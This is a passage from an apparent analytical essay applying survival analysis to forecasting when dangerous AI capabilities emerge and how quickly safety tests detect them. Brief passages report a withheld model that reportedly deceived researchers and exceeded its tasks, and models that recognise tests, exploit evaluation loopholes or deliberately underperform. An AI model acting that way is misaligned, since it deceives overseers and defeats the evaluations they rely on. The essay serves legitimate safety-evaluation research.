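| Third blind test | Different learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe revised the rule before the third test because an experiment had shown that the original could fail. Halving the learning rate lengthened the gap between precursor and crossing by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size lengthened it by a factor of 2.35. A forecast of 975 steps after the alarm would have been far too early in both cases. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened not to affect the overall timescale.

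The ratio of the precursor time to the emergence time was much more stable. Across 80 runs from all the experiments, the median ratio was 0.843, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865. The emergence time can therefore be estimated by multiplying the precursor time by 1.19. A stable ratio is expected if changing a setting stretches the whole timescale, as in an accelerated failure time model. Howe found this pattern after the fact, so it needed a separate blind test.

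The revised rule is more robust but much less precise. Its interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, which covers the full range in the 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval is about 6,100 to 7,500, almost as wide as the spread of crossings in the original 30 runs. The rule is therefore most useful in a new configuration, where nobody knows the timescale yet. It covered all five crossings in the third test, but the ratios there were between 1.16 and 1.23, so a far narrower interval would also have covered them. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage starts at 48%.

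Some evidence suggests that the order of events holds in larger models. At 1 billion tokens, the public OLMo-2 checkpoint had the previous-token head but no copying advantage. The capability was present at the next checkpoint Howe lists, at 21 billion tokens. In the first generation of OLMo, the precursor also appeared before the capability.

### Three kinds of run without a crossing

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a crossing in which an alarm goes off. Howe distinguishes three kinds of such run:

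| Kind of run | Why it didn't cross | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Out of budget | Training stopped too early | It may have been correct |
| Structurally blocked | The network settled on the wrong solution | It is false if the network is really stuck |
| Deliberately blocked | The experimenter removed something the capability needs | It is false |

A run that reaches the end of its training budget without a crossing is right-censored, so counting its alarm as false could penalize a good precursor. Giving each forecast a deadline avoids most of this problem. If an alarm predicts a crossing within 1,125 steps and the run continues for another 5,000 without one, the forecast was wrong, even if a crossing would have happened later. If training stops 500 steps after the alarm without a crossing, the forecast remains unresolved.

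In the clearest test, Howe deliberately blocked induction in 15 models. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, where induction doesn't help, and five had a single layer, which can't form the two-step circuit. None set off the alarm.

That test was easier to pass than it looks. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten models without repetition and cause false alarms. The head never formed (its score peaked at 0.061) because predicting that language required only the current token. The blocked runs therefore lacked both the precursor and the capability, so they couldn't show whether the alarm could distinguish one from the other.

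The false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the blocked runs. A run that never crosses is observed until the end, so a noisy alarm has more chances to misfire than in a run that crosses early. If an alarm had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misfiring at each test, it would go off falsely in 63% of runs after 1,000 independent tests. A false-alarm rate should therefore be reported with the length of observation.

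### A language that fooled the precursor

Howe next built a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. In ten runs where induction couldn't form, the original alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, because the previous-token head had formed for this other use.

The fix was to require both the previous-token head and a partial improvement in copying at the same test. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave false alarms in two of ten runs. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of this language or the ten runs without repetition in the original language. In ten runs that learned induction, the combined signal ranked the crossing times perfectly and appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the crossing (range 1,525 to 2,100).

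Howe had fixed the combined rule before seeing these results, which makes them more convincing. Still, zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Across all 33 blocked runs in the language experiments, the upper limit is about 9% if we treat them as one population. Howe considers an alarm acceptable if its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 59 blocked runs without an alarm. The combined signal might also give false alarms in a third language, for example one where both the head and some cruder form of copying are useful.

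### Calibration that did not transfer

The failures were more serious in Howe's earlier collection of 466 grokking runs, which covered modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Alarm thresholds fitted in either domain didn't work in the other.

Even within the digit task, changing the training recipe could make a forecaster fail. One forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, 60% of the grokking delay, with no false alarms in structurally blocked runs. Howe then fitted it only to ordinary runs and tested it on runs where an intervention held the size of the weights fixed, and its lead collapsed. The forecaster had learned to suppress false alarms using the size of the weights, and the intervention had broken the link between that size and grokking.

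A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps after the same change, but it was more prone to false alarms. Combining the probe with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier work on the mechanism, rather than one fitted to these runs, kept a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no crossings. Knowledge of the mechanism therefore transferred better than the fitted thresholds.

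In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. Some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before crossing the threshold. Another probe, which used no labels, seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but it failed a confirmation test that Howe had planned in advance. It had mostly detected which runs had received an intervention.

### Whether other studies counted the failures

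Most precursor studies give much less information about runs where the capability didn't emerge. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* uses as its precursor a collapse in the number of directions that a model's internal activations occupy. The collapse came before the capability in 100% of hard tasks, but it occurred within the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size, so it would precede anything a model learned later. The 100% figure also leaves out the hardest multiplication task, which the smallest model hadn't learned after 100,000 steps. That model might have learned the task with more training, because a version with one layer frozen for the first 1,000 steps learned it at step 84,000.

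Xu tracked how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, a measure that rises before grokking. Of 13 runs on a task that translates commands into actions, 12 grokked, and 11 of those showed the precursor first. Xu fitted a formula for the lead to those 11:

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

The formula's R² is high, at 0.990, partly because the lead is defined as the grokking step minus the precursor's step. When the precursor comes early, the lead nearly equals the grokking step. For a run that groks at step 115,000, about the slowest in the experiment, the formula gives a lead of roughly 140,000 steps, which would put the precursor before the start of training.

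The forecast in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* is also based on runs that grokked. It uses spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly the activations spread over different directions, which falls as grokking approaches. The paper's headline error of 4.1% applies immediately before grokking, when predicting that grokking was about to happen would have been almost exact. The 95% range for a single run is more useful, at about 6,000 steps either way. The spread between the ten seeds implies that predicting the average grokking time for every run would have given a range of about 8,000 steps either way, so spectral entropy improved the forecast only modestly.

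The paper describes one case where an alarm based on the entropy threshold would have been false. In a simpler network without attention, entropy fell to 0.15, far below the 0.609 threshold that preceded grokking in the transformers, yet the network didn't generalize within 80,000 steps.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* is more careful, because it reports alarms in both groups. Its alarm goes off when the model's output probabilities stop following a simple short-term pattern. The results on new seeds depend strongly on how large a departure counts:

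| Rule | Warned before grokking | Went off in runs that didn't grok |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Chosen rule | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Strict | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

Some of the 12 runs that did not grok probably needed more training. Training stopped at step 6,000, and the paper notes that without weight decay some seeds generalize only after 500,000 steps. Grokking that late would be little evidence that the alarm was right, though, because its median lead in successful cases was about 1,000 steps. Based on the results at step 6,000, the chosen rule gave four correct warnings and six false ones, so an alarm raised the estimated chance that a run would grok from 29% to 40%.

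## Forecasting dangerous capability onset in a new run

For a run that hasn't started, the most useful forecast is the probability that a run of its size and recipe will have crossed by compute c:

F(c | x) = P(T ≤ c | x) = 1 − S(c | x)

Here T is the emergence time measured in compute, and x is everything known about the run in advance, such as its size, data and training method. The developer chooses both c and x, so the forecast shows how changing the plan would change the risk. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional forecasts for this reason. A decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

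A forecaster could define the onset of a dangerous capability as reaching a threshold score on a test such as ExploitGym, in which models try to turn 898 known software flaws into attacks that let them run code of their choice. The test's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws permit such an attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If they are right, no model could reach a threshold of 75%, however dangerous it was.

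Suppose we use smaller runs to make a central estimate of the compute at which a new, larger run will cross the capability threshold. The table shows the probability of a crossing for different compute budgets, calculated in two ways. The first counts only the 8% spread between seeds typical of Kataria's grokking runs. The second assumes that half of forecasts for an untried scale miss by a factor of at least 1.4, the low end of the error range Kataria found for untried settings.

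| Budget as a share of the central estimate | Seed spread only | With realistic forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 99.7% | 67% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 92% |

A developer who planned to stop training at half the central estimate might conclude that the run was safe, even though the chance of a crossing was about one in twelve. Most of that risk comes from uncertainty about how emergence time changes with scale, and very little comes from differences between seeds. Both columns assume that every run would eventually cross. If 20% of runs never would, each probability falls by a fifth.

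### Too early for small models, too late for large ones

As derived earlier, leaving out failed runs makes emergence in a typical run look too early and differences between groups look too small. A forecast that extends the trend across model sizes therefore understates how much scale speeds up emergence, and can predict emergence too late in larger models.

In a hypothetical example, the hazard is constant and the mean emergence time falls fourfold with each tenfold increase in model size. Researchers train models of the two smallest sizes for 143,000 steps. For each size, they average the emergence times of only the runs in which the capability emerged, then extend the trend to larger models.

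| Relative size | True mean | Runs that cross by step 143,000 | Mean of the successes | Forecast from the two smallest sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 16% | 69,000 | |
| 10 | 200,000 | 51% | 63,000 | |
| 100 | 50,000 | 94% | 41,000 | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 12,500 | over 99.9% | 12,500 | 52,000 |

At the smallest size, the average success comes more than ten times too early, while at the largest the forecast is four times too late. The late forecast is more dangerous because the capability would appear long before a developer expected it.

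The error also affects compute estimates. If a step takes ten times as much compute at each larger size, the compute needed for the capability actually rises 2.5-fold per size, but an estimate from the successful runs gives a ninefold rise.

Including the runs that never crossed corrects the estimate of the mean time to crossing. At the smallest size, 100 runs would train for about 13.1 million steps in total and produce about 16 crossings, or roughly 800,000 steps per crossing, which is the true mean. If the hazard isn't constant, an accelerated failure time model that includes the censored runs makes the same correction. If seeds cross at very similar times, leaving out the failures can remove entire sizes from the trend.

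### What a few runs without a crossing can rule out

Suppose n independent runs of the same size, recipe and budget all finish without a crossing. If each had a probability p of crossing, the chance of this result was (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a crossing | Upper bound on the crossing probability |
|---|---|
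| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One frontier run without the capability therefore rules out almost nothing about a second run. But the bound is a limit on p, not an estimate of it. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, one failure would leave a 1 in 3 chance that the next run develops the capability, and ten failures would leave a 1 in 12 chance.

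A single run is much more informative when the spread between seeds is known from elsewhere. Suppose one run crosses the capability threshold after 10^26 operations. If the spread is 8%, a second run with the same recipe should cross within about 22% of that figure, with 95% confidence. If the hazard is constant instead, the 95% range extends from one 39th of that figure to 39 times it. Small-scale seed experiments could therefore help even a developer who can afford only one large run, provided that the spread stays similar at the larger scale, which nobody has shown.

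### The first of many runs

A developer cares about its own next run, but the rest of the world is exposed to the first crossing anywhere. With n independent runs, the probability that at least one has crossed by c is

1 − (1 − F(c))^n

If each of 20 independent runs has a 10% chance of developing the capability, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The capability will therefore probably appear in at least one run, even though it probably won't appear in a typical one.

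The first crossing also comes earlier than a typical one. How much earlier depends heavily on the spread:

| Number of runs | First crossing, constant hazard | First crossing, normal spread of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the mean | 100% of the mean |
| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 20 | 5% | 85% |
| 100 | 1% | 80% |

If the spread is roughly normal at 8%, the first of ten runs crosses only about 12% early. The second column fits the evidence on seed spread better for grokking under a fixed recipe, but copying times in the small Pythia models vary far more than 8%. It is unclear which column is closer for a capability nobody has studied across seeds.

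### Runs that share a recipe

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but developers use similar architectures, data and hardware, and they copy one another's methods. If something in a shared recipe decides whether the capability appears, many runs will succeed or fail together. In each row below, a single run has a 10% chance of crossing, and all 20 runs use the same recipe:

| Source of the 10% chance | At least one of 20 crosses |
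|---|---|
| Luck in each run separately | 88% |
| Half of recipes give each run a 20% chance, the rest give none | 49% |
| One recipe in ten always works, the rest never do | 10% |

The expected number of crossings is two in every row. Dependence between runs makes it less likely that any run crosses and more likely that several do at once. It also makes the first crossing a stronger warning about the other runs. Once one run has crossed, every other run's chance of crossing rises from 10% to 20% in the second row and to 100% in the third.

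There is some evidence of this clustering among frontier developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could no longer rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Similar models may have reached similar abilities within a year of each other, but the companies may also have adopted similar tests and become cautious together. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than observing it.

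The zero-crossing bound is also weaker when seeds share a recipe. If none of ten seeds of one recipe crosses, the upper bound on that recipe's crossing probability is 26%. For predicting whether a different recipe would work, the ten seeds count as only one trial, so the bound returns to 95%.

### What blocks transfer to frontier models

Howe trained 118 language models for the forecasting experiments described earlier, all on a single consumer graphics card. A frontier developer usually has one run of each recipe and no comparison runs in which it deliberately blocked the capability, so it can't measure how often an alarm would be false. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical thing for developers to adopt, because they can in principle remove the training signal for a capability at any scale. For a weapons-related skill, that might mean training a comparison model without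 the relevant scientific texts. This would be expensive at full size, but a developer could start with smaller models.

A second obstacle is that most capabilities of concern, as Howe notes, have no known precursor, whereas induction does. Finding one takes research into how each capability works inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that research, explains that extrapolation can predict total loss before training but fails for individual capabilities because of abrupt transitions. In the most explicit work on forecasting a single behavior, researchers predict which training sequences a model will memorize, using smaller, fully trained models and partly trained checkpoints of the model itself. A dangerous capability, however, is harder to specify in advance than a sequence of text.

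Training recipes also change between runs, and a change can remove the cause of a delay in learning. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output depends on a few positions in the input. The models normally went through long plateaus, but they learned smoothly and almost at once when the researchers biased the attention towards the correct positions. Another architecture, MLP-Mixer, was ten times better than a transformer at learning which positions mattered. A survival curve from the original transformers would have been useless for forecasting when either the biased transformers or MLP-Mixer would learn the task.

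Frontier recipes rarely change that much at once, but gradual improvements add up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the compute a capability requires, so any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If a capability needs eight times the threshold compute today and that requirement halves every year, then in three years a run at the threshold will reach the capability. x should therefore include the recipe's date.

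Measuring training progress in pretraining compute also misses some sources of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training, and from letting models use more computation while answering. A forecast based on pretraining compute could therefore predict that a capability won't emerge before the run ends, even though a few weeks of post-training would produce it.

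### Models missing from the public record

Outside forecasters face a further problem because developers don't release every model they train. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI withheld it for its conduct, so the decision isn't evidence that the model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. But Gangwar reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help. A trend fitted to released models therefore leaves out a model that was probably among the most capable.

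The distortion would be worse if developers withheld models because they had crossed the threshold. Suppose three of 20 runs cross and their developers keep all three private. The public record then contains 17 runs and no crossings, which gives an upper bound of 16%, while the full record gives 34%. Analysts can't simply treat withheld models as right-censored, because the reason they are missing is related to the event.

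Outside evaluators can partly fill the gap, but companies may limit what those evaluators publish. The nonprofit AI evaluator METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anyone forecasting from that evidence would have to rely on METR's judgment.

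### The case for aggregate trends

Many forecasters would reply that this seed-level detail is unnecessary because overall frontier progress has been fairly regular. Two papers use methods that don't require repeated runs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The best used a model's release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on one scale and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

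A run's total benchmark score can be predictable even if individual skills appear at random, because much of the randomness averages out across tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, and by some point in training a run has an independent 50% chance of having learned each one. Which tasks a given seed has learned will be unpredictable, but the standard deviation of total scores across seeds will be only 2.5 percentage points. Real tasks aren't independent, so actual scores vary more than this.

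Trends in the best released models also include some of the advantage of having many runs, because each point is the best of several attempts. They therefore don't describe a typical run, and are better suited to forecasting when any developer will have a capability than whether one particular run will.

The most recent evidence supports continued rapid growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Under the original measure, the horizon had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models lag at work that requires judgment. METR's staff did not consider any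 of the model-designed evaluations useful. The trend is therefore more informative about tasks that a computer can check than about a dangerous capability that depends on judgment.

Forecasts of the pace itself have been both too high and too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

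*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, by contrast overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months.

The rate of progress can also change while a forecast is in use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that took a year at the old rate would now take between four and nine months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that the UK government now estimates that cybersecurity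 capabilities double every four months instead of every eight.

Epoch AI's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, is the best test of an aggregate trend on a dangerous capability. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found a roughly linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Someone who relied on the trend would have been broadly right about the direction, but would have expected the capabilities of Mythos Preview, the model that mattered most, several months too late.

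The index also didn't show which skill had improved. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but the evidence that it was better at finding new ones was unclear. The result also depended on the checkpoint. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much stronger. The model would have crossed any threshold between those two levels during its development, but the calendar trend treats both versions as one point.

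For frontier models, an aggregate trend is the better starting point because comparable seed-level data don't exist. The forecast should include a wide distribution around the trend's central estimate, and this distribution should be wider for a narrow capability than for the overall index. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that trends in compute and scaling laws have predictive value, but they warn that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

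### Training time and calendar time

Converting compute to a date requires a start date and a rate of computation:

date of crossing = start date + T / (compute per day)

A seed difference of a few percent in the compute a capability needs is negligible in most forecasts, but it can shift the date by months if it pushes the crossing past the end of the run's budget. Suppose a run uses its budget in 100 days, and the next run starts on day 180 with twice as many chips. A capability that needs 90% of the first budget appears on day 90. One that needs 105% appears in the second run, around day 232. Needing 17% more compute therefore delays the capability by 142 days.

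By contrast, a long delay to a run may have only a small effect. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. If nothing else changed, every crossing in that run would come 42 days later.

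*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so a developer has more of it when reaching each later level of capability. If computing power grows by 15% during a six-week pause and continued research cuts the compute needed for a capability by 10%, training that would have taken 100 days to reach that capability takes 78. The capability then arrives 20 days late instead of 42.

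The effect of a pause also depends on other developers. If five companies have equal and constant hazards and one of them stops for 42 days, the combined hazard falls by a fifth during that time. The group needs 42/5, or about 8, extra days to make up the lost cumulative hazard, so any first crossing after the pause comes about 8 days later. The delay would be shorter if the paused company caught up.

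The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modeled how much a six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions, so the exact figure matters less than how far it falls below 42 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These claims can both be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead without much changing when the first developer anywhere reaches dangerous capabilities.

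A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies repeatedly to the research process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a waiting period before a developer may use each new frontier model to help build the next. The AI Futures Project's estimates for this policy cover different milestones, so they aren't directly comparable with the two to three days, but they are much larger:

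| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the waiting period applies to each new model. It is still limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

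The value of a pause depends on what the developer does with the added days as well as how many there are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes a risk of catastrophe that accumulates per month from one that accumulates per unit of capability gained. A pause reduces the total risk of the second kind if safety research in the meantime makes each gain in capability less dangerous, but not if the developer later trains the same model in the same way. Anthropic's six weeks could therefore be worth more than two or three days, depending on how much its security and alignment improve before training begins.

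## The delay between onset and detection

A forecast estimates when a run will cross a threshold, but a developer must test the run to learn whether it has crossed. The detection lag is the time between the crossing and the first test that reveals it. It depends on how often the developer tests and how reliably each test finds a capability that is present.

### Testing as periodic inspection

When a safety test detects a capability, we know only that the capability emerged sometime after the last earlier test that would have detected it.

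Suppose tests are a fixed interval Δ apart, and each one detects a capability that is present with probability q, independently of the others. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, the next test comes Δ/2 later on average. Each miss then adds another Δ. The first test misses with probability 1 − q, the first two both miss with probability (1 − q)², and so on, so the expected number of misses is (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + ..., which adds up to (1 − q)/q. Therefore

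expected lag = Δ/2 + Δ(1 − q)/q

For tests three months apart, this gives:

| Detection probability q | Expected lag | Expected lag in months | 95% of crossings found within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5Δ | 1.5 | 2.9 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75Δ | 2.3 | 5.8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.5Δ | 4.5 | 13 months |
| 0.2 | 4.5Δ | 13.5 | 40 months |

A test that works half the time triples the average lag of a perfect one, and the slowest detections take far longer than that.

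Imperfect tests also make a crossing harder to date afterwards. If q is 0.5 and the crossing was about equally likely in every past interval, there is a 50% chance that it came after the most recent negative, a 25% chance that it came one interval earlier, and a 12.5% chance that it came two intervals earlier. To be 95% sure of including the crossing, we have to count the five most recent intervals.

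### Why repeating a weak test adds little

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the tests are independent. A model that fails once because it tried the wrong approach may succeed the next time. But a hacking test that gives the model no way to run code will probably miss the same ability every time.

Suppose a test always works on half of the models that have a capability and never works on the other half. Its average detection probability is 0.5, but a capable model has a 1 in 2 chance of testing negative four times in a row, compared with 1 in 16 if the tests were independent. If a model had a 20% chance of having the capability before testing, four negatives from this test would reduce that only to 11%, while four independent negatives would reduce it to 1.5%.

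Variation in q between models increases the average lag even if every model's capability is eventually detected. For a given q, the expected lag is Δ(1/q − 1/2), so when q varies we have to average 1/q across models. If q is 0.9 for half of the models and 0.1 for the rest, the expected lag is 5.1Δ, although the average q is still 0.5. This is the frailty problem again, except that the hidden differences are in how easily a test detects each model's capability.

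Adding a different kind of test is therefore often more useful than repeating the same one. If the first test always misses the same 50% of models and a second test catches half of those, running the second test once cuts the share missed to 25%. Repeating the first test would leave it at 50%.

### What weak elicitation does to the record

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). If elicitation is weak, a run that has crossed the threshold can still produce a negative result. Unless there are also false positives, this error can only make the recorded onset too late and the survival curve too high.

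If a share F(t) of runs has crossed the threshold by time t, and a single round of testing detects a fraction q of them, the apparent survival is 1 − qF(t). When 60% of runs have crossed and q is 0.5, apparent survival is 0.7 instead of 0.4. If repeated tests miss the same runs each time, the curve levels off at 1 − q even when every run eventually crosses, just as it would if a fraction 1 − q of runs never acquired the capability.

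Missed crossings also weaken the bounds from runs with no detected crossing. With perfect tests, ten such runs gave an upper bound of 26% on the crossing probability. If each test detects only half of the crossings, the bound doubles to 52%.

Anthropic's (2026) public record of changes to its safety policy shows a trade-off between testing often and testing well. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had used the extra time to improve elicitation. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but it lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

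By the lag formula, that change helps only if the rushed tests were quite poor. If the rushed tests would have found half of all crossings, the six-monthly tests must find 80% to match the rushed tests' average lag of 4.5 months. If the rushed tests would have found two-thirds, even a perfect test every six months is no faster. The argument for waiting is much stronger if the rushed tests would have missed the same capability each time, because repeating them would never have found it.

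Models can also make elicitation harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognizes a test could fail many tests for the same reason, which is the worst case for the independence assumption.

### Allowing for missed crossings

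The interval-censored estimates described earlier treat each negative as proof that the run had not crossed. For an imperfect test, the likelihood has to include the possibility that earlier negatives were wrong. Let pⱼ be the probability that a run crosses between tests j − 1 and j. A run with its first positive at test k contributes

p₁q(1 − q)^(k−1) + p₂q(1 − q)^(k−2) + ... + pₖq

Each term is one possible crossing interval, multiplied by the chance that every test after the crossing missed it until test k. A run with m negatives and no positive contributes

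S(tₘ) + p₁(1 − q)^m + ... + pₘ(1 − q)

Suppose there are three tests, 20% of runs cross in the interval before each one, and q is 0.5. By the third test, 40% of runs haven't crossed. Another 2.5%, 5% and 10% crossed in the first, second and third intervals but tested negative every time, so 57.5% of runs have only negative results. About 30% of those runs have already crossed.

We can't estimate q, the probability that a test detects a capability the run already has, from the times of the first positives unless we assume a shape for the survival curve. Late crossings with a good test can look like early crossings with a poor one. Researchers can keep testing a run after its first positive and see how often the test succeeds, but this overestimates q because it includes only runs where the test worked at least once. If a test can also give false positives, the likelihood needs another term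 for runs that test positive before they cross.

Retesting old checkpoints with a stronger test can recover much more information about onset. Suppose a weak test first succeeds at step 80,000, and a stronger one developed later fails at step 30,000 but succeeds at 40,000. The crossing then lies between those two steps, and the weak test was at least 40,000 steps late. Comparing the two tests across many checkpoints also gives an estimate of the weak test's q. Researchers should also retest the runs that never passed the weak test, because otherwise those runs will still look as if they never crossed.

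Retesting only works on saved checkpoints, and it may change the event being measured. If the stronger test relies on tools invented after the model was trained, it measures what people can do with the model today, which may be more than anyone could have done with it at the time. The onset dates found with the old and new tools are both useful. If the model's weights are public or stolen, the new tools matter most, because an attacker can use them with the old model.

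### A formal model of the highest danger detected

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early formal model of this problem. It places danger on a single scale, y, where an AI model's true level is yₜ. Tests aimed above yₜ detect nothing, so the evaluator's estimate, ŷ, which is the highest level that any test detects, is a lower bound on yₜ.

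The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity function, r(y). It works like a hazard, except that the calculation starts at the model's true level and goes downward, so r(y) is the rate of detection at level y when no test has detected anything higher. Statisticians call this a reverse hazard. The probability that the estimate is no higher than y is the probability that every test between y and the true level misses:

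P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

This has the same form as S(t) = exp(−H(t)). If r is a constant k, the estimate soon lags the true level by 1/k on average, and the chance of having detected a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y*)).

In their main illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by 1 per time step. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. The expected lag is 0.5 steps for the stronger tests and 1.5 steps for the weaker ones, which miss the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

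A fourfold difference in sensitivity produces only a threefold difference in lag because Bova and colleagues average only over the crossings that the tests detect. This conditional mean causes the same problem as before. In a second scenario, they reduce the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. For the weaker set of tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%, yet the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27. They note that the lower figure leaves out the missed crossings.

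A restricted mean, which here counts each missed crossing as a lag of 5 steps, removes the paradox. The published figures fit detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger. At a rate of 0.5, cutting the harder tests raises the weaker tests' average lag from 1.8 steps to 2.8.

Bova and colleagues also consider evaluators who concentrate on one part of the scale. If evaluators test only near today's models, they can miss a higher threshold, and the chance of missing it exceeds 80% when it lies above the level where testing drops off. If they test only far above today's models, they don't see danger rising until it is close. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between the two.

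The model depends on strong assumptions. It puts all dangers on one scale, but an AI system could be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. It also assumes there are no false positives. The exponential formula treats misses at different levels as independent, so a system that hides its abilities could be much further above the estimate than the formula implies. The model also needs r(y) as an input. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it would be hard to infer sensitivity from them.

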